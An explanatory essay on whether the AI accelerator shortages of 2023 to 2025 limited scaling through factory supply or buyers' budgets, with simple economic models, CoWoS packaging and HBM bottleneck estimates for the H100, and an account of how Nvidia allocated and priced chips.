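# The AI chip shortages of 2023 to 2025 as evidence that supply limited scaling

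## How a chip shortage can show what limits AI scaling

From 2023 to 2025, companies ordered more AI accelerators than the chip industry could deliver. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Google's TPU and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), specifically the H100 and its successors. AI developers have made their models more capable partly by using more computing power, which is called scaling, so a lack of chips could have held back AI progress. Money could also have held it back, because a large training cluster costs billions of dollars and the companies that pay for it do not know in advance what it will earn.

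Researchers had trouble telling these limits apart even before the H100. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that the computing power used to train the largest models doubled about every 10 months between 2016 and 2022, compared with every six months for the overall trend. It lists the global chip shortage of 2020–22 and the cost of training among the possible explanations for the slower growth. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the production of data-center GPUs as a bottleneck and named higher spending as the main driver of growth in training compute. These statements can both be true, because higher spending may increase computing power from year to year while chip production limits the increase in any one year.

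### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator consists of a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and a package that joins them. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists the makers. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces the silicon wafers that are cut into logic dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Finished accelerators go into servers, the computers that fill a data center. Nvidia designs its chips but outsources manufacturing, and it names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its final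 products. One of its current systems joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a liquid-cooled unit.

Google and Amazon also design accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google works with the chip company Broadcom, while Amazon relies on its own Annapurna Labs and on outside partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Their chips need the same kinds of wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's.

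An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many can be built. If TSMC has dies for 100,000 chips and the memory makers have HBM for 50,000, the industry can ship only 50,000.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that exists, or that developers could buy at once, but that nobody yet uses for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The amount used for frontier AI could therefore jump. AI forecasters have long used the term, in several ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies it to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody works out the software. Many more such systems would then probably follow the first almost immediately. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time.

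The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that the term has no agreed definition and suggests defining it as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A comment below the post adds that forecasts should look at how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted, not at the global supply. This is close to the sense given above.

The cause of a chip shortage affects how quickly developers could acquire the part of an overhang that they would have to buy. If money is the limit, a developer that finds richer investors, or persuades its existing ones with a striking result, can order chips and have far more computing power within months. If factories are the limit, the same spending raises prices or diverts chips from other buyers, and the world's total grows only as fast as factory capacity. Owners of accelerators that are already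 installed and busy with other work could still reassign them without waiting for new chips. Researchers disagree about what the shortages imply for an overhang once these installed chips are counted.

### What counts as a shortage

Economists at RAND, an American research institute, faced a similar puzzle in the 1950s. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether the United States had a shortage of scientists and engineers, and in what sense a shortage can exist. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*, they point out that people who can no longer afford something at its new price often speak loosely of a shortage, meaning that they cannot get it at the old price. Their example was the "servant shortage" of the Second World War.

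Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, defines a shortage more strictly, as the amount by which demand exceeds supply at the current price. It appears in the market as unfilled orders. Textbooks treat shortages as temporary because the price rises until it reaches the clearing price, at which buyers want exactly the quantity on sale. Arrow showed that a shortage can persist if demand keeps growing, because the clearing price rises while the actual price is still climbing toward it.

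Arrow's model covers many connected markets, but for a single one it reduces to two equations. Let *X* be the shortage, counted in chips, and *p* the price. At an unchanged price, demand grows by *e* chips a quarter. Each extra dollar on the price narrows the shortage by *m* chips, since buyers want fewer and suppliers offer more. For each chip of shortage, the seller raises the price by *k* dollars a quarter. Then:

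d*p*/d*t* = *kX*

d*X*/d*t* = *e* − *mkX*

The shortage starts at zero and levels off at *e*/(*mk*). The price eventually rises by *e*/*m* a quarter but stays below the clearing price, and the gap between them approaches *e*/(*m*²*k*).

In an invented example, demand grows by 10,000 chips a quarter, each $1 increase in price reduces the shortage by 5 chips, and the seller raises the price each quarter by $50 for every 1,000 unfilled orders. The backlog then settles near 40,000 chips, while the price rises by $2,000 a quarter and stays $8,000 below the price that would clear the shortage. A seller that reacted twice as fast would halve both the backlog and the price gap, but the price would still rise by $2,000 a quarter because that rate depends only on demand and supply.

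So fast-growing demand and a seller that is slow to raise prices can make a queue last for years, even without a price cap or a fault in a factory. The queue for accelerators has lasted. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said everybody in the supply chain was "running flat out" and that demand would support growth well above the 70 percent the company had forecast for its fiscal year 2028. Huang was describing his own company's order book, however, and has reasons to describe it favorably.

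### One buyer and the whole market

A chip market is supply-limited when more spending by all buyers together would not soon produce more chips. It is budget-limited when buyers could get more chips, at about the going price, by spending more. MacroScan's *Demand-constrained versus Supply-constrained Systems* explains that the Hungarian economist János Kornai made much the same distinction between whole economies. Extra spending raises output and employment in a demand-constrained system, with little effect on prices, but does not raise output in a resource-constrained one.

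Even rich companies have limited budgets. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points to uncertain returns and very large costs. The AI company xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of its Colossus cluster. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

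For a single buyer, a small formula holds both limits:

*Q* = min(*B*/*p*, *A*)

The number of chips a buyer gets, *Q*, is the smaller of the number it can afford, *B*/*p*, and its allocation, *A*. *B* is the buyer's budget, *p* is the price of a chip, and *A* is the number of chips the seller assigns to that buyer when it cannot fill every order.

A company with $3 billion to spend can afford 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. If the seller allocates it only 40,000, the company pays $1.2 billion and has $1.8 billion left over. Doubling its budget to $6 billion would let it afford 200,000 chips, but it would still receive 40,000.

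If the seller instead charges $75,000 per chip, the same $3 billion buys exactly 40,000 chips. The company doesn't have to wait and has no money left over. Its finance department would say that more money would buy more chips, so the company looks limited by its budget. But the factories have made the same number of chips as before. The higher price has moved $1.8 billion from the buyer to the seller and removed the queue.

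The finance department would be right that a bigger budget would get its own company more chips. If five such companies each spend their full $3 billion on a quarter's total output of 200,000 chips, the clearing price is $15 billion divided by 200,000, or $75,000, and each company gets 40,000 chips. If one company then doubles its budget, total spending rises to $18 billion and the clearing price to $90,000. That company now gets about 66,700 chips and the other four get about 33,300 each. If all five double their budgets, the price rises to $150,000 and each company gets 40,000 chips again.

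| Budgets | Clearing price | Chips for the first company | Chips for each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at $3 billion | $75,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| First company at $6 billion | $90,000 | about 66,700 | about 33,300 | 200,000 |
| All at $6 billion | $150,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |

The limit on one buyer can therefore differ from the limit on the whole market, and evidence about one can mislead about the other. A start-up that cannot raise funds is limited by its budget even while the largest cloud companies are queuing for chips. A developer can also grow very fast while the market's total is not growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-center AI chips, and notes that large developers can keep growing for a while by taking a bigger share.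 A company that went from 10 to 40 percent would have four times the computing power without any increase in world output. This matters for an overhang because the size of the largest training run depends on how much computing power one developer can gather.

Chip designers are in the same position with their own suppliers. Smartphones and PCs also use advanced logic wafers, so a designer that wants more of them for AI chips can outbid a phone company and get them fairly quickly. Packaging and HBM go almost entirely to AI, which leaves much less capacity to bid away from other uses. Epoch AI observes that designers had to wait for new capacity in both.

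### How time changes the answer

Chip output is fixed only in the short run. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an accelerator's logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Most chips that ship this quarter therefore contain dies made last quarter, so offering more money now can add only a few to this quarter's shipments.

Over a longer period, money can pay for new packaging and memory lines and eventually for whole chip plants, which typically take three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes an adjustment time of two years, with a range from one to four, so the stock of AI hardware can grow by about half each year before the extra cost of expanding quickly becomes significant. Beyond that, buyers pay a premium that rises steeply. *GATE* uses an exponent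 of 4 for computing hardware and 2 for ordinary capital, so doubling the pace multiplies the premium by sixteen instead of four. These values are assumptions, chosen because the supply chain is hard to expand, and nobody has measured them directly.

Somebody has to pay for chips before they are made. Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that it has faced lead times (the wait between order and delivery) of more than 12 months, and that it has paid premiums and deposits and signed long-term agreements to secure supply. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its commitments at $390 billion in November. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly gone further and offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon.

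Paying early is risky. Nvidia warns that it may be unable to cut its commitments in time if it has misjudged demand, and says that past misjudgments have left it with too few products in some cases and too many in others. A supplier asked to build a plant runs the same risk over a longer period. This caution means that a budget limit can cause a later supply limit. If nobody in 2021 would pay for the packaging lines that buyers turned out to need in 2023, then no amount of money could have ended the shortage in 2023, even though a decision about money had caused it. The same market may therefore be limited by supply over a quarter and by budgets over three years, so calling it supply-limited means little without stating the period.

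### What each hypothesis predicts

Over periods of up to about a year, the two hypotheses make different predictions about five things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| | If factory output is the limit | If budgets are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rise when buyers have more to spend; resale prices exceed the seller's own price if it charges less than the clearing price | Stay about level when buyers spend more; sellers discount to find customers |
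| Lead times | Longer than production takes, and growing with orders | Close to the time production takes |
| Spare factory capacity | None at the scarcest step | Idle lines or unsold chips |
| Unspent cash | Buyers are left with money they meant to spend on chips | Buyers spend what they set aside and could get more chips if they had more |
| Response of output to more money | Little or none until new capacity opens | Output rises soon, at about the same price |

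None of these signs is conclusive alone. Prices are the easiest to find and perhaps the easiest to misread. According to course material from Stanford, the most constrained layer of the supply chain can charge the most, which explains Nvidia's very high profit margins. But a company with few rivals can also earn high margins when nothing is scarce. And a seller may keep its price down during a shortage, perhaps to preserve customers' goodwill, which leads to a modest price and a long queue. In the example above, the same factory output could sell for $30,000 with a queue or $75,000 without one, so prices and lead times are only informative together.

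Lead times can overstate demand. A buyer that expects to receive 40 percent of its order has a reason to order more than it needs, or to place the same order with several sellers, so the queue contains more chips than buyers would pay for. If supply improves, buyers can quickly cancel the extra orders.

The best public figures for spare capacity are estimates. Epoch AI judges that logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have been in tight supply since 2023, and calculates how much of each the four largest designers of AI chips used. It cautions that the remainder does not measure idle capacity, because it also includes what other companies bought, stocks held by partners and errors in the estimates.

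Unspent cash is even harder to interpret, because *B* in the formula is a company's budget for chips, not the cash in its accounts. A cloud company may hold tens of billions of dollars and still have a small chip budget because it does not want to spend the money on accelerators. Better evidence would be a company that announced a budget for accelerators, failed to spend it, and said deliveries were the reason.

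How output responds to spending is the evidence closest to the definitions, but it takes time to observe. If spending jumps and output rises two years later, that fits both hypotheses, because new plants would have had time to open. If output rises within a few months at an unchanged price, the factories probably had spare capacity, unless new capacity paid for earlier happened to open just then.

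## 2023: why H100 output could not keep up with orders

When orders for the H100 began to climb in early 2023, much of the chip industry had spare capacity. Phone and PC makers were buying fewer chips, and data centers had cut back on non-AI chips. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) wrote in *AI Capacity Constraints* that TSMC's 5-nanometer (5 nm) production lines, among its most advanced, had fallen below 70 percent of capacity. They wrote for SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates make up much of the public evidence about this shortage.

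The idle lines could make H100 dies. TSMC makes these dies in the same factory in Tainan, Taiwan, using 4N, a customized version of its 5 nm process. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report on export rules by the think tank IFP, TSMC can switch a line between versions of the 5 nm process by adjusting settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main tools.

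Money did not look scarce either. In an online discussion of overhangs in April 2023, one participant put the computing cost of a language model's final training run at about $40 million and called it tiny compared with a big technology company's value of roughly $1 trillion. A thousandth of that value would have paid for 25 such runs. A company cannot spend its market value, but the comparison shows how small training budgets still were. Someone replied that, for reasons they did not fully understand, nobody could simply spend $1 billion on computing power.

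H100 orders exceeded output partly because companies needed chips both to train models and to offer them to users. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that the H100 would remain sold out until the first quarter of 2024, although Nvidia was raising shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter. They also reported that OpenAI had too few GPUs to release models that handle images as well as text, or versions that could read longer documents.

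### From silicon wafer to server

Making an H100 takes about half a year and involves several companies. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on a 300-millimeter silicon wafer. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*, Patel said that a customer who raised an order would wait at least three months for chips from TSMC, even if work began at once. In one analysis, Epoch AI dates the making of the die to 16 weeks before shipment. In a more detailed model, it counts from the finished wafer and uses about 10 weeks.

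In 2023 many wafers went into storage because Nvidia had ordered them for H100s and NVSwitch chips, which connect H100s, well before it could use them. TSMC held the nearly finished wafers in what the industry calls a die bank until packaging lines came free. Patel and colleagues explain that this suited both companies because TSMC kept its production lines busier and Nvidia got a somewhat better price for committing to buy the finished product later. TSMC also carried the wafers on its own books, which kept them out of Nvidia's inventory.

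After TSMC completes a wafer, testing the dies and cutting them apart takes one to four weeks. The memory has to be ready by then. Memory makers build each HBM stack by placing eight memory dies on top of a controller die and connecting the layers with vertical copper channels through the silicon. The H100 SXM, the version for large servers, has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 80 gigabytes in all. A blank piece of silicon fills the sixth position and supports the package.

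CoWoS packaging comes next, which *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes. TSMC first makes the interposer, the thin layer of silicon wiring that sits under the dies. It etches deep holes in a blank wafer, fills them with copper and lays several levels of wiring on top. Machines then place the tested logic and memory dies on this wafer, and an oven melts the solder that holds them. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimeter, which exposes the copper. It then cuts the wafer into separate packages and solders each one to a base that connects it to a circuit board. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for all this, including final assembly and testing.

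SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Ramp* describes what happens to the chip next. Foxconn (Hon Hai) builds the package into a module. Wistron mounts eight modules on a board with four NVSwitches and cooling, and Nvidia sells the board to server makers. To show why suppliers' accounts lag behind orders, the article gives an example with deliberately exaggerated delays, in which production begins in March, Nvidia records the sale in July, and a cloud company starts renting out the servers in November. In the interview, Patel put the usual time from order to installation at four to six months.

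The die bank shortened the wait for later orders. Because TSMC had already made the dies, a new packaging line could deliver H100s two or three months after it opened, without another three-month wait for wafers. But as long as the bank held more dies than the lines could package, ordering more wafers would not get any H100s delivered sooner.

### Why packaging and memory had no slack

TSMC could easily find wafers for Nvidia because most of its wafers go to other products. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the two million H100s expected for 2024 would take only about 5 percent of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. A modest fall in phone sales would free more wafers than that.

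CoWoS and HBM already went mostly to accelerators, so they had no such reserve. According to Patel and colleagues, AI orders had used up all the slack by the first quarter of 2023.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* says the supply of logic wafers has also been tight since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with 5 nm lines running below 70 percent of capacity or with Epoch AI's own 5 percent estimate. Epoch AI's component data begin in 2024, so SemiAnalysis is probably the better source for 2023.

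Memory supply depended largely on one company. SK Hynix began making HBM3, the generation most H100s used, in June 2022, and a year later it still had more than 95 percent of the market. Samsung expected to ship HBM3 in the second half of 2023. Micron promised a newer generation for early 2024, but Patel and colleagues doubted that promise because Micron was still struggling to mass-produce the best grade of an older generation.

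TSMC had plenty of floor space for packaging. In June 2023 it opened a plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, that was larger than all its other packaging plants combined and had room for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month. That was roughly ten times what TSMC's CoWoS lines could then handle, although the new plant would also serve other packaging methods. But TSMC had yet to install most of the plant's tools, so most of its clean room, the dust-controlled space for production lines, was still empty.

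The tools come from many firms. SemiAnalysis counted 28 suppliers behind CoWoS and HBM production, and in July it reported that TSMC was placing rush orders with equipment makers. Patel pointed out that lead times vary across the supply chain. A production line cannot start until the last essential machine arrives, so paying one supplier to hurry may achieve nothing. Epoch AI adds that the staff need special training. TSMC could save a little time by borrowing equipment from a simpler phone-chip packaging method that had spare capacity and shares some steps with CoWoS, such as grinding and molding.

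The interposer is thin enough to crack, and a failed package wastes a good logic die and five good memory stacks. Epoch AI estimates that between 95 and 99 percent of packages made with this version of CoWoS work. A new line with a lower yield (the share of its output that works) would waste more HBM, which was also scarce.

The same risk discouraged other packaging companies. Shilov's *TSMC* (2023) reports analysts' view that contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor had little reason to expand. They would have to invest heavily for thin margins, and a single failure could ruin hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of other companies' chips. They also had to buy their interposers from a chip manufacturer such as Taiwan's UMC. TrendForce's *CoWoS Demand Surges* (2023) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies other than TSMC could package about 3,000 wafers a month.

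TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) reports that JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan doubted these other packaging companies could quickly start packaging the H100. He expected them to concentrate on older Nvidia chips such as the A100. That would still have helped, because every A100 packaged elsewhere would have left room on TSMC's lines for an H100.

### What TSMC and Nvidia told the public

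Nvidia and TSMC both blamed packaging for the shortage. TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023) reported in August that Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, had ruled out a wafer shortage and misjudged demand as causes. He says in Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA* that people who speak of a GPU shortage really mean a shortage of "some component on the board".

In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told the newspaper Nikkei that the problem was "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity" and not a shortage of AI chips. He said TSMC could not meet all its customers' needs but was trying to support about 80 percent, and he expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half. Earlier in the year, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said the company would double its CoWoS capacity in 2024.

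JPMorgan used industry surveys to reach a similar estimate, with shortages of between 20 and 30 percent. It identified CoWoS as a key bottleneck and said HBM was also short. The surveys may well have included TSMC's own customers and suppliers, so JPMorgan's estimate is only partly independent of Liu's.

Liu's statement is more credible because he was admitting that his company had let customers down, although a full order book also pleases investors. His 80 percent refers to what customers requested, which may have been more than they needed, but there would have been no shortage only if a fifth of the requests were excess. Outright duplicate orders were less likely than among buyers of finished GPUs, because few of his customers could place the same order with a second packager.

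Boyle's claim that Nvidia had not misjudged demand is harder to accept. Patel and colleagues quote Wei saying that a customer had phoned within the past two days to ask for a big increase in packaging, "especially in the CoWoS". They thought TSMC had probably not expected so many AI orders so soon. Wei did not name the customer, but Nvidia was by far the largest user of those packaging lines, and a company that had foreseen the demand of 2023 would have wanted them a year earlier.

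In late August, however, Morgan Stanley wrote that Nvidia did not expect CoWoS capacity to restrict its H100 shipments in the next quarter. Nvidia may simply have already matched its shipment plan to the number of chips TSMC could package, or memory may have become the tighter limit. The published summary does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

Estimates of when the shortage would end ranged from mid-2024 (SemiAnalysis) to early 2025 (Liu). The earlier estimate was closer for the H100. In April 2024, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 Chip Heat Declines, CoWoS Capacity Eases* (2024) reported smoother supply, though demand had also fallen.

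### Converting packaging wafers into H100s

The statements about packaging can be checked against Nvidia's H100 shipments. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and the trade press. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Top GPUs Are In Big Demand For AI*, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, gives 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month in 2023. TechPowerUp's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) reports a TrendForce forecast of 12,000 a month by the end of that year. Later estimates suggest TSMC exceeded that forecast.

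The number of H100s also depends on how many packages fit on one packaging wafer. This is much smaller than the number of dies on a logic wafer, because each package needs an interposer large enough for the 814-square-millimeter logic die and six memory positions. Epoch AI calculates packages per wafer from the size of the interposer and counts each memory stack as 11 by 11 millimeters. With three positions on either side of the die, the H100's interposer must measure at least 48 by 33 millimeters, nearly twice the area of the die. A regular grid fits about 28 interposers on a wafer, assuming gaps of a millimeter or two between them and a 3-millimeter rim around the wafer.

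Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also uses the number 28, but describes it as a count of dies. One note there applies it to packaging wafers, and another to logic wafers after accounting for defects. The number is consistent with the geometry if it counts packages, but it looks low for good dies. More than 60 H100 dies fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI elsewhere assumes that 50 to 85 percent of advanced dies work, which would give at least 30 good dies per wafer and perhaps more than 50.

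H100 output cannot exceed the supply of any one part:

output = min(dies, HBM sets, packages)

The package estimate assumes 8,500 CoWoS wafers a month, or 25,500 a quarter. JPMorgan expected Nvidia to account for 60 percent of CoWoS demand in 2023, which would be 15,300 wafers a quarter. At 28 packages per wafer and a 97 percent yield, those wafers would produce about 416,000 working packages a quarter.

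For memory, TrendForce forecast that accelerators would carry a total of 290 million gigabytes of HBM in 2023. A quarter of that is 72.5 million gigabytes. If Nvidia also received 60 percent of the memory, that was enough for about 540,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

TSMC's idle 5 nm lines alone could have made more than enough H100 dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 130,000 5 nm wafers a month in late 2023. If that was 70 percent of capacity, the unused 30 percent would have been about 56,000 wafers a month, enough for 4.7 million H100 dies a quarter even at 28 good dies per wafer.

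| Part | Main assumption | H100s per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Idle 5 nm lines only | about 4.7 million |
| HBM sets | 60 percent of all HBM in accelerators | about 540,000 |
| Packages | 60 percent of 8,500 CoWoS wafers a month | about 416,000 |

The smallest number is 416,000, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of about 400,000. The die estimate combines figures from different parts of the year, but dies would have been the limit only if that estimate were more than ten times too high.

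The packaging and memory rows are closer together, and the memory figure is probably too high because it includes HBM2e, an older generation used in the A100, while the H100 mostly used HBM3. The supply of suitable memory may therefore have been well below 540,000 sets, perhaps below the number of packages. The calculation indicates that the limit was packaging or memory rather than logic wafers, but it does not prove that packaging was the tighter of the two.

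The central packaging estimate of 416,000 H100s depends on its assumptions. It falls to about 320,000 with 8,000 wafers a month, half of them for Nvidia, and a 95 percent yield, and rises to about 450,000 with 9,000 wafers, a 60 percent share and a 99 percent yield. Nvidia was also still making A100s on the same lines. If A100s took a fifth of its wafers, the central estimate would drop to about 330,000. Raising capacity to the planned 12,000 wafers, with the original share and yield and no A100s, would give about 590,000.

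The match with SemiAnalysis's shipment forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firm bases them partly on CoWoS and HBM supply. JPMorgan forecast that TSMC would produce 1.8 to 1.9 million sets of H100 chips in 2023. That also fits the packaging figures, but only if Nvidia used its whole 60 percent share for H100s and TSMC averaged about 9,500 wafers a month.

Sales figures are a more independent check. Epoch AI calculates from Nvidia's data-center revenue and a price of $30,000 per chip that the company could have shipped at most about 1.6 million H100s by the start of 2024. The analyst firm Omdia counted 650,000 delivered to major companies. JPMorgan's total therefore probably includes other Nvidia chips, or packages that had not yet reached customers. Packaging capacity can explain the rough scale of H100 output in 2023, but these figures are not precise enough for an exact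 count.

### Idle wafer lines and the role of money

Packaging was the scarcest step in H100 production, so TSMC's idle 5 nm lines don't show that buyers lacked money. Nvidia had already committed to buy more dies than TSMC could package, which a company short of money is unlikely to have done. Spending more on wafers would only have added to the stock of unpackaged dies.

The low cost of packaging is also evidence that budgets did not limit H100 output. Epoch AI estimates that a CoWoS wafer of the type used for the H100 cost about $12,000 in 2024 and 2025, or roughly $440 for each working package. The H100 sold for about $30,000. TrendForce reported in August 2023 that TSMC was charging 20 percent extra for rush orders, which would add about $90 per H100. Nvidia could have paid several times the normal packaging price and still made money on every chip. The shortage would have ended quickly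 if paying more could have immediately increased TSMC's packaging output.

A single customer could still get more packaging capacity. DigiTimes reported that Nvidia had secured packaging for an extra 10,000 wafers in 2023, enough for about 270,000 H100s, at 1,000 to 2,000 wafers a month. Some of this capacity was probably new and some might otherwise have gone to other chip designers, but the reports do not include the split. Only the new capacity would have raised world accelerator output.

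This helps to explain the doubt somebody raised in April about spending $1 billion on computing power. That sum would buy about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or roughly a twelfth of a quarter's output. One large technology company could plausibly have obtained that many. Ten companies trying in the same quarter would have needed five-sixths of all the H100s Nvidia could ship, when the chip was already sold out into the following year.

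Over a quarter or two, then, supply limited the H100 market. The evidence includes the idle wafer lines, which would prove little without the unfilled orders that Liu described. Over a longer period, investment did raise output. The planned expansion from about 8,500 packaging wafers a month to 12,000 would increase capacity by about 40 percent within about half a year. JPMorgan expected 28,000 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2024, more than three times the mid-2023 level.

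TSMC could have had those lines earlier if it had ordered the tools in 2022, but few customers had given it reason to before ChatGPT appeared that November. Patel dated the start of the GPU rush to that month, and Wei's customer was still calling to ask for more CoWoS capacity in mid-2023.

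## 2023 to early 2024: how Nvidia divided the H100s and priced them

Packaging and memory limited how many H100s the industry could make in 2023, and nobody outside Nvidia knew how many more its customers wanted. In August 2023, Clay Pascal estimated demand at about 432,000 H100s, worth roughly $15 billion at $35,000 each. His widely shared blog post, *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, draws on conversations with cloud executives, company founders and engineers.

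The total of 432,000 chips is a sum of guesses. It includes 50,000 for OpenAI, 22,000 for the start-up Inflection, 30,000 for each of four large clouds (Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle), 100,000 for specialized GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda, and 10,000 for each of four smaller AI companies, among them Anthropic. For Meta, Pascal suggests 25,000 but has heard that the company wants 100,000 or more. The total assumes 100,000 for Meta and would fall to 357,000 with the lower figure.

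Pascal warns that the estimate counts some chips twice, once for a cloud and once for the company that would rent them. OpenAI rented from Azure, for instance, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Removing OpenAI, Inflection, Anthropic and Character.AI, which all rented from clouds on the list, would cut the total by 92,000, to 340,000. That probably removes too many, because OpenAI's 50,000 is more than the 30,000 assumed for all of Azure. The estimate also omits Chinese companies and financial firms, and it gives no date by which buyers wanted the chips.

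Nvidia's data-center business had taken in $4.28 billion from February to April 2023, so Pascal's $15 billion estimate of demand looked like most of a year's sales. Revenue then grew faster than Pascal expected, to $10.3 billion in the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*, and to $14.5 billion and $18.4 billion in the two after that, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. These figures include networking equipment and older chips, but the total for the six months to January 2024 was about $33 billion, more than twice the demand Pascal had estimated. In February 2024, Huang still expected demand to exceed supply for the rest of the year. Either the estimate was far too low or, as in Arrow's model, new orders kept arriving while Nvidia filled the old ones.

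### What OpenAI postponed

The most detailed account of what an AI company gave up for lack of chips comes from a private meeting in London in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 20 developers. One of them, Raza Habib of the software company Humanloop, published his notes as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). The post was soon taken down at OpenAI's request, according to *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), but copies survive.

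According to Habib, the GPU shortage was delaying many of OpenAI's near-term plans. Most GPT-4 users could give the model about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. OpenAI had announced a version that took 32,000 but could not offer it widely. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, needs computing power that grows with the square of the text's length, so a text four times as long needs sixteen times as much.

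OpenAI also lacked the GPUs to expand fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data. Nor could it run more private copies of its models for customers who committed $100,000 in advance. It had shown that GPT-4 could handle images, but most users would have to wait for that feature until 2024, when more GPUs would be running. Altman also blamed the shortage for most complaints about slow and unreliable service.

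Altman had a reason to blame hardware, and OpenAI's software choices made the shortage worse. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* notes that OpenAI had not yet adopted low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. But Altman made the same complaint in public. Pascal quotes him as saying that OpenAI would love people to use its products less "because we don't have enough GPUs".

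Habib's list consists almost entirely of services for users and includes no delayed training runs. The effect on frontier training is harder to see, although a GPU running ChatGPT cannot train the next model at the same time. Altman said elsewhere that OpenAI was short of chips for both training and running models and, if forced to choose, would rather have more for running them.

Money alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem quickly, because Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company and supplied its computing power, was short of GPUs itself. VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* reports that Microsoft's annual report described GPUs as critical to its cloud business and warned of outages if it could not get the infrastructure it needed. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own employees.

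### How Nvidia chose who got chips

Nvidia sold many H100s through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Smaller cloud providers bought the servers and rented them to start-ups, while the largest cloud providers dealt more directly with Nvidia. In both cases, Nvidia decided how many chips each customer could have.

Pascal writes that Nvidia gave each customer a quota but might exceed it for some end users. For example, 10,000 H100s that Azure requested for its general business counted against its quota, but if Azure wanted them for Inflection, and Nvidia was enthusiastic about Inflection, Nvidia might supply them in addition to the quota. Nvidia wanted to know who would use the chips, and it preferred well-known companies and start-ups with experienced founders.

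Huang confirmed part of this on an earnings call in February 2024. In Rev's *Nvidia Q4 2023 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2024), he said that cloud providers know their allocations in advance, and that Nvidia can get "a twofer" by allocating chips to a cloud provider and bringing it a customer for them. He did not say that such chips fell outside the quota.

Nvidia's allocation practice probably steered scarce chips toward frontier AI. Inflection, in which Nvidia had invested, expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023, almost as many as the roughly 25,000 that Pascal estimated in August for all of Google's cloud.

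CoreWeave did even better. It was the first cloud to offer H100s, and Pascal put its total at 35,000 to 40,000, although this counted bookings, not chips already running. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave too. One likely motive was to increase competition among clouds, making Nvidia less dependent on a few giant customers. Large cloud providers still accounted for more than half of its data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2024.

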